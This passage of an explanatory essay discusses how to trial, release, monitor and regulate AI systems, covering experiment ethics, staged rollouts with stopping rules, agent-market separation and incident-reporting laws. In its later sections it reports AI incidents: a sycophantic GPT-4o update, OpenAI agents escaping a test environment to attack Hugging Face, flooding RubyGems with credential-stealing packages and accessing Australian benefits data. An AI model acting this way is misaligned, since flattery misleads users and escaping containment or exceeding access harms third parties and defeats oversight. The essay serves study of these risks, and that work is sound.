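The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that society experiments with new technology whether or not anyone calls it an experiment. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) starts from David Collingridge's dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it is too entrenched to change. Trying harder to predict the effects helps only up to a point, so van de Poel recommends introducing technology gradually and deliberately learning from the results. He draws on the ethics of medical research to derive 16 conditions for doing this responsibly.

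Medical researchers normally ask each participant for informed consent. Van de Poel thinks this can't work for many technologies. Nobody could have asked every driver on Interstate 24 for consent. If everyone affected had to agree, one person could block a project that benefits millions. And people can't consent to risks that nobody yet knows about. He therefore replaces individual consent with four conditions: participants receive information, a democratically legitimate body approves the experiment, participants can influence how it runs, and they can withdraw.

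The Penda study met part of this standard. Kenya's health ministry, Nairobi's county government and an ethics committee approved it. The researchers used only the records of patients who had signed the clinics' general consent form, and the committee decided that separate consent was unnecessary. This decision was reasonable for a tool that only advised clinicians, but it would be less reasonable for one that made decisions itself.

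Other conditions concern harm. The experimenter should first use other reasonable means of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests. She should then contain possible harm, expand the experiment gradually, watch the results, and be able and willing to stop. Harm should be reversible, and where it isn't, the people harmed should receive compensation. Different groups should share the benefits and risks fairly, with extra protection for vulnerable people. After the fee trial, Airbnb ran a second one with the groups swapped, so that hosts who were at a disadvantage in March had the advantage for a week in April. This was fairer on average, though a host who lost an Easter booking may not have got an equally good one back.

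A benefits agency would find it hard to meet these conditions when testing software that stops payments. Claimants are vulnerable, they have no other agency to go to, and repaying the money later does not undo an eviction. The agency could begin in shadow mode, as Penda did with half its clinicians, and compare the software's decisions with caseworkers' decisions. This is safe, but it can't show how claimants or caseworkers would react to decisions that take effect. The agency could then let the software approve payments but not stop them, so that mistakes would mostly be overpayments, which it can afford and partly recover.

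Some of the conditions also conflict with good experimental design. If people who dislike a tool exercise their right to withdraw, the results from those who remain make it look better than it is. When an experimenter randomises whole towns, individuals can't easily withdraw. Containment favours small trials, but ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 people. Van de Poel calls his list a first attempt, and it doesn't specify which condition to relax in such cases. Mollen's *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* also discusses unequal treatment and regulatory arbitrage, in which a company chooses to experiment where the rules are weakest.

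The alternative to a trial is often releasing the system to everyone at once, which exposes more people and makes its effects harder to measure because nobody is left for comparison. This is a strong argument for a trial when a company would otherwise go ahead anyway, but a weak one when the authorities could refuse permission.

### Harms that no trial can measure

Some harms are too serious to risk in an experiment. Experimenters may not, for example, randomly assign cities to a power grid run by untested AI agents to find out how often it collapses. What they learned would not justify the harm, and the trial would break van de Poel's condition that experimenters expand gradually to avoid large-scale harm. Analysts have to study such dangers through simulations, hazard analysis, or accidents and near misses in similar systems.

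Other effects have no possible control group. The United States has one stock market and one presidential election at a time. If half of American investors take advice from similar AI models, the other half still trade at the same prices, and any crash affects them too. A researcher could compare countries, but there are few of them, they differ in many ways, and their markets affect one another. Similarly, a trial can show that workers with an AI tool earn more than those without it, but not what happens to wages when every worker has one.

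Most trials end before slow effects appear. A radiologist who relies on AI marks for ten years may lose the ability to spot a tumour without them, but a two-year study would be too short to detect this. People may also behave differently during a trial. Fraudsters have little reason to study a payment system that covers 2 per cent of claimants for three months, but they have a strong reason once it covers everyone. A system can therefore pass a large, careful trial and still fail after it is fully introduced.

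Trial results also go out of date. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, and designed AI Consult so that engineers could replace the model. When Korom and colleagues published their results in July 2025, they named three stronger models that had not been available during the study. A clinic that switches to one of them may get better advice, but nobody has tested that combination of model, software and staff.

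## Staged release, monitoring and limits on damage

Even a large, careful trial can miss harms, so one response is to prepare to catch and contain them early. This takes less foresight than other methods, but it helps only with harms that people can notice in time and stop.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Van de Poel's argument for introducing technology gradually starts from Collingridge's "dilemma of control" (*The social control of technology*, 1980), which is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects. A benefits agency that has just bought an AI system can cancel the contract. Cancelling is harder five years later, when the caseworkers who did the job without it have left and other agencies' software relies on its decisions.

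Collingridge recommended making decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone easily, rather than trying to predict better. Following this advice, the agency would keep some experienced caseworkers, even though their salaries look wasteful while the system works.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and power. Another reason to doubt the dilemma is that a company can replace a model on millions of devices within hours. But an agency can't replace its staff and their habits as quickly, so its service may not return to how it was even after the old software is restored.

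### Stages, warning signals and a stopping rule

In a staged release, a company first gives a new system to a small share of users, perhaps 1 per cent. Beforehand, its staff choose which warning signals to watch and write down a stopping rule, such as the number of complaints at which they will halt the release. If the signals stay within bounds for an agreed period, the company expands the release to 10 per cent of users and later to everyone. It keeps the old system ready so it can switch back.

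Staff should write the rule in advance because people who have just launched a product can easily explain away a bad figure. Spain's AI regulator advises providers of high-risk systems to make similar preparations. Its guide covers indicators, automatic alerts and a contingency plan, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance With The European Artificial Intelligence Act*.

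Suppose the benefits agency has a million claimants, and that 2 in 1,000 report a wrongly stopped payment each week under the old system. It gives the new system to 10,000 claimants, so it expects 20 reports a week if nothing has changed. It decides to halt the release if it receives 31 or more in a week. If the reports are independent of one another, the chances are:

| Effect of the new system | Average reports a week | Chance of a halt in any week |
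|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 1.3% |
| 10 per cent more wrongly stopped payments | 22 | 4% |
| Twice as many | 40 | 94% |

The rule detects a large fault almost at once, but it has a 13 per cent chance of causing a needless halt over ten weeks. It would probably miss the smaller fault for months. Among a million claimants, the smaller fault would be easy to detect, because a rise from 2,000 reports to 2,200 is far more than chance would produce. But at that scale, the fault would be wrongly stopping 200 extra payments a week.

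### What delay costs

A harm that keeps doubling grows during any delay by a factor of

2^(delay / doubling time)

If harm doubles every 3 days and takes 12 days to detect and stop, it grows 16-fold (2⁴), so ten defrauded claimants become 160. Suppose 6 of those days pass before the figures look unusual, 4 while managers decide what to do, and 2 while engineers restore the old system. With a stopping rule agreed in advance, the managers might need only one day, which would cut the total to 9 days and the growth in harm to 8-fold.

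Harms that can spread from person to person or from computer to computer, such as a fraud technique or malicious code, tend to double repeatedly as they spread. Releasing a system to only 1 per cent of users does not contain such a harm, because it can spread to the rest. If it doubled every 3 days, it would spread from 1 per cent of a population to all of it in about 20 days.

OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows that rolling back an update quickly does not make up for poor warning signals. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Although it acted within three days, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

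Marketing AI Institute reports that the standard tests did not measure flattery, and that people who tried the update raised concerns but the release went ahead. A small trial had gone well because users liked the new version. A longer trial might not have helped, since flattery can improve the signal the company was watching.

### Harms that set off no alarm

Staff can miss a harm that grows slowly, even when they monitor a well-chosen signal. Suppose they compare each month's wrongly stopped payments with the previous month's and investigate any rise of 10 per cent or more. If the number rises by 3 per cent a month, they never investigate, although it doubles in two years. If they compared each month with the level before the release, they would investigate in the fourth month.

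Other harms are spread too thinly for anyone to complain. If pricing software adds €10 to the monthly rent of a million flats, tenants lose €10 million a month, but few of them will know why. No landlord's own records would reveal the cause. Finding it would require rent data from the whole market and a comparison with places where landlords don't use the software.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

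Kolt and colleagues propose that regulators should be able to intervene early and on a large scale, adapt their rules, and use thresholds for action that suit complex systems.

Early intervention has been compared to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good before a disease has spread, when the evidence is weakest. Regulators also have to act on a large enough scale. If thousands of firms use a flawed trading tool, human inspectors cannot check them all, so automated oversight may become necessary. It has its own risks, including that the overseeing system makes the same mistakes as the tool.

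Adaptive rules come from climate and environmental policy, where regulators revise a measure as they learn how it works. Kolt and colleagues observe that existing AI frameworks allow for revision but don't specify what information should prompt it. They see advantages in this, because no list of triggers can anticipate everything. But a regulator without a written trigger can put off a decision indefinitely, just as a company without a stopping rule can. Governments can also revoke flexible rules entirely, as President Trump did with his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025.

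Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators may have to act on incomplete evidence, for example by tightening safety standards after interim red-teaming results. Critics object that such precaution gives up too many of a technology's benefits. Kolt and colleagues reply that when a harm spreads through connected systems, the losses from waiting can grow multiplicatively, while those from acting early often grow only additively.

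They give no numerical threshold and leave that to future research, but an invented case shows how one might work. A regulator suspects a fault in a trading tool. Suspending the tool costs €100,000 a day. If the fault is real, it has done €50,000 of damage so far, and the total doubles every 3 days until the regulator finishes investigating:

| Length of investigation | Cost of suspension | Damage prevented if the fault is real | Suspend if the chance of a fault is above |
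|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | €1.2 million | €0.75 million | Not worthwhile |
| 24 days | €2.4 million | €12.8 million | 19% |
| 36 days | €3.6 million | €205 million | 1.8% |

When an investigation will take a long time, the regulator should act on a suspicion even if it is probably wrong. But this depends heavily on how quickly the damage doubles, which is hard to estimate early on. If it doubled every 6 days, suspending the tool for 36 days would prevent only about €3.2 million in damage, less than the suspension would cost. A regulator who often acts on a 2 per cent chance will be wrong about 49 times in 50, which may make companies less willing to report problems.

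Companies could apply such thresholds themselves, but Kolt (2024) argues against relying on them to do so, because leading AI developers are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the harm they cause to society.

### Resilience and irreversible harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely less on restricting AI and more on resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, rejects estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe because forecasters have no similar past events to count and no precise model. They prefer policies that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government.

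They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences. Such limits would increase the risk of shared failures by making more applications depend on a few models. They would also leave society unprepared if somebody leaked or copied a restricted model.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 sequel by Kapoor and Narayanan from the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses cybersecurity as its example. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers and defenders could both get these tools, and defenders used them to find and repair the flaws first. The essay concedes that such transitions were painful, since teenagers at one point brought down major websites, and that governments have invested too little in resilience.

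The main objection to relying on recovery is that some harms, such as death, are irreversible. Even a small risk of failing to recover also adds up over repeated shocks. If a society has a 99 per cent chance of recovering from each of 100 independent shocks, its chance of recovering from all of them is only about 37 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, because they count some prevention as resilience. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which hinders a biological attack whether or not the attacker used AI. But people can block a route to disaster only if they have identified it, so this approach still requires some foresight. They also have to build the defences before the shock, and LawAI, a research institute, argues that the institutions needed to govern very powerful AI will take years to develop.

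Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that some of their measures, such as encouraging the open release of models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They support those measures on the assumption that AI resembles earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that even if AI's effects were gradual at first, this would not show that AI resembles those technologies, but it accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct.

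### Trading halts and separate markets for AI agents

Some damage spreads too fast for a committee to stop. Stock exchanges therefore use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. The pause gives people time to check whether prices make sense. In the United States, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

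A badly designed trading halt can make a fall in share prices worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell at once. On 7 January the market closed after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. The two limits were probably too close together, which makes the episode weaker evidence against halts in general.

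No single exchange can halt AI agents that trade across many websites. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, considers separating the agents' markets from the human economy instead. The paper uses the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another. The permeability of a sandbox economy is the extent to which events inside and outside it can affect each other. If permeability is high, something like the flash crash could spread to ordinary businesses and households.

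One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency and have people supervise its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose a hotel accepts bookings in the agents' currency but can exchange only €5,000 of it a day. If the currency collapses, the hotel loses what it has not yet exchanged, but the limit slows the panic and gives people time to respond. The limit also applies on normal days, when it may stop the hotel from exchanging enough to pay its cleaners.

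More separation would have more drawbacks of this kind, and Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a completely sealed market "would be useless". Separation also protects less as more of the economy moves into the agents' market. A hotel that earns nearly all its income from agents would suffer in a crash whatever currency the agents used.

Separation also requires companies to cooperate, because none of them alone controls how permeable the whole economy is. A company whose agents wait for approval may lose customers to one whose agents don't. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a large and permeable agent economy to emerge by default. Technical boundaries may also fail, as one did when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

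### Incident reporting in 2026

Regulators can order a halt only if they learn of the danger. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that European authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, with one channel for complaints and another for anonymous reports from insiders. An industry executive quoted in the article expects that orders to correct a system or stop using it will matter more at first than fines.

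The EU AI Act usually gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 10 days if someone has died and 2 days in especially serious cases, according to Infor.pl's *Nie każdy błąd AI można naprawić. Przepisy przewidują poważne incydenty i procedury*. A harm that doubles every 3 days grows 32-fold in 15 days. The EU has postponed most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

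These rules may not cover slow and collective harms at all. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, point out that the draft guidelines assumed one system causes one event. Under that assumption, a petrol station would not have to report that its software and a rival's had together raised prices.

American state laws set a high threshold of harm. California's law, as METR summarises it, covers risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois share a definition of the incidents developers must report. Three of its four categories require actual harm, though in some cases a single injury is enough. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer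 in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The paper concludes that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the Hugging Face attack under any of these laws. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a bill in Congress would replace the three states' reporting rules with federal ones.

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The legal duty to report is uncertain because lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems, not for the models inside them. The European Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches in the definition, but they do not bind companies.

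LawAI recommends that California require reports of observable events, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls, even if no one is harmed. It also recommends requiring reports of near misses and giving the state power to investigate. This would be much better for early detection than a threshold of 50 casualties, but officials would have to sort through many more reports, as American nuclear regulators had to before Three Mile Island.

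An Australian case shows how long detection can take. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to data at Services Australia, the government's benefits agency, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The prime minister called the effects on privacy minor. The government has since agreed to consider mandatory reporting within set deadlines.

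British financial regulators will require faster reports from March 2027, generally within 24 hours of a firm deciding that an incident is serious enough to report. Mondaq's *New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules For UK Regulated Financial Institutions* explains that the rules cover all kinds of operational failure and larger firms will have to identify any supplier involved. If ten banks report trouble with one AI model on the same morning, regulators could recognise a shared fault that no single bank could see.

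### Sandboxes and live testing

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets firms try out new products under its supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has one for financial firms and another for those still experimenting with AI. Its newer programme, AI Live Testing, is for firms ready to use AI in real markets. The FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms each (FCA, 2025).

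NatWest, Monzo and Santander took part in the first group, which tested uses such as financial advice and help with debt, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*. The second group, which includes Barclays, Lloyds and UBS, began testing in April 2026. Its trials involve real customers and cover money laundering checks and payments made by AI agents, according to Retail Banker International (2026). If each firm tests only its own system, the trials may not show how different firms' agents interact.

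Applications to the FCA's regulatory sandbox and a related service rose by 49 per cent in a year. This shows that firms want help, but it does not show whether supervision prevents harm. The FCA (2026) will not publish its evaluation of the second group until early 2027.

Published accounts do not yet include a clear case of a reporting law or a sandbox catching a serious AI harm early. Hugging Face had detected and disclosed the July attack before OpenAI revealed its part in it. The best evidence for watching a release closely still comes from companies and clinics, such as Penda's discovery in the first month that AI advice was arriving too late. Successes may also go unnoticed, because a fault that a company stops when only 1 per cent of users have the system rarely makes the news. Companies could supply better evidence by publishing how many releases they halted at each stage and which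 harms they found only after full release.
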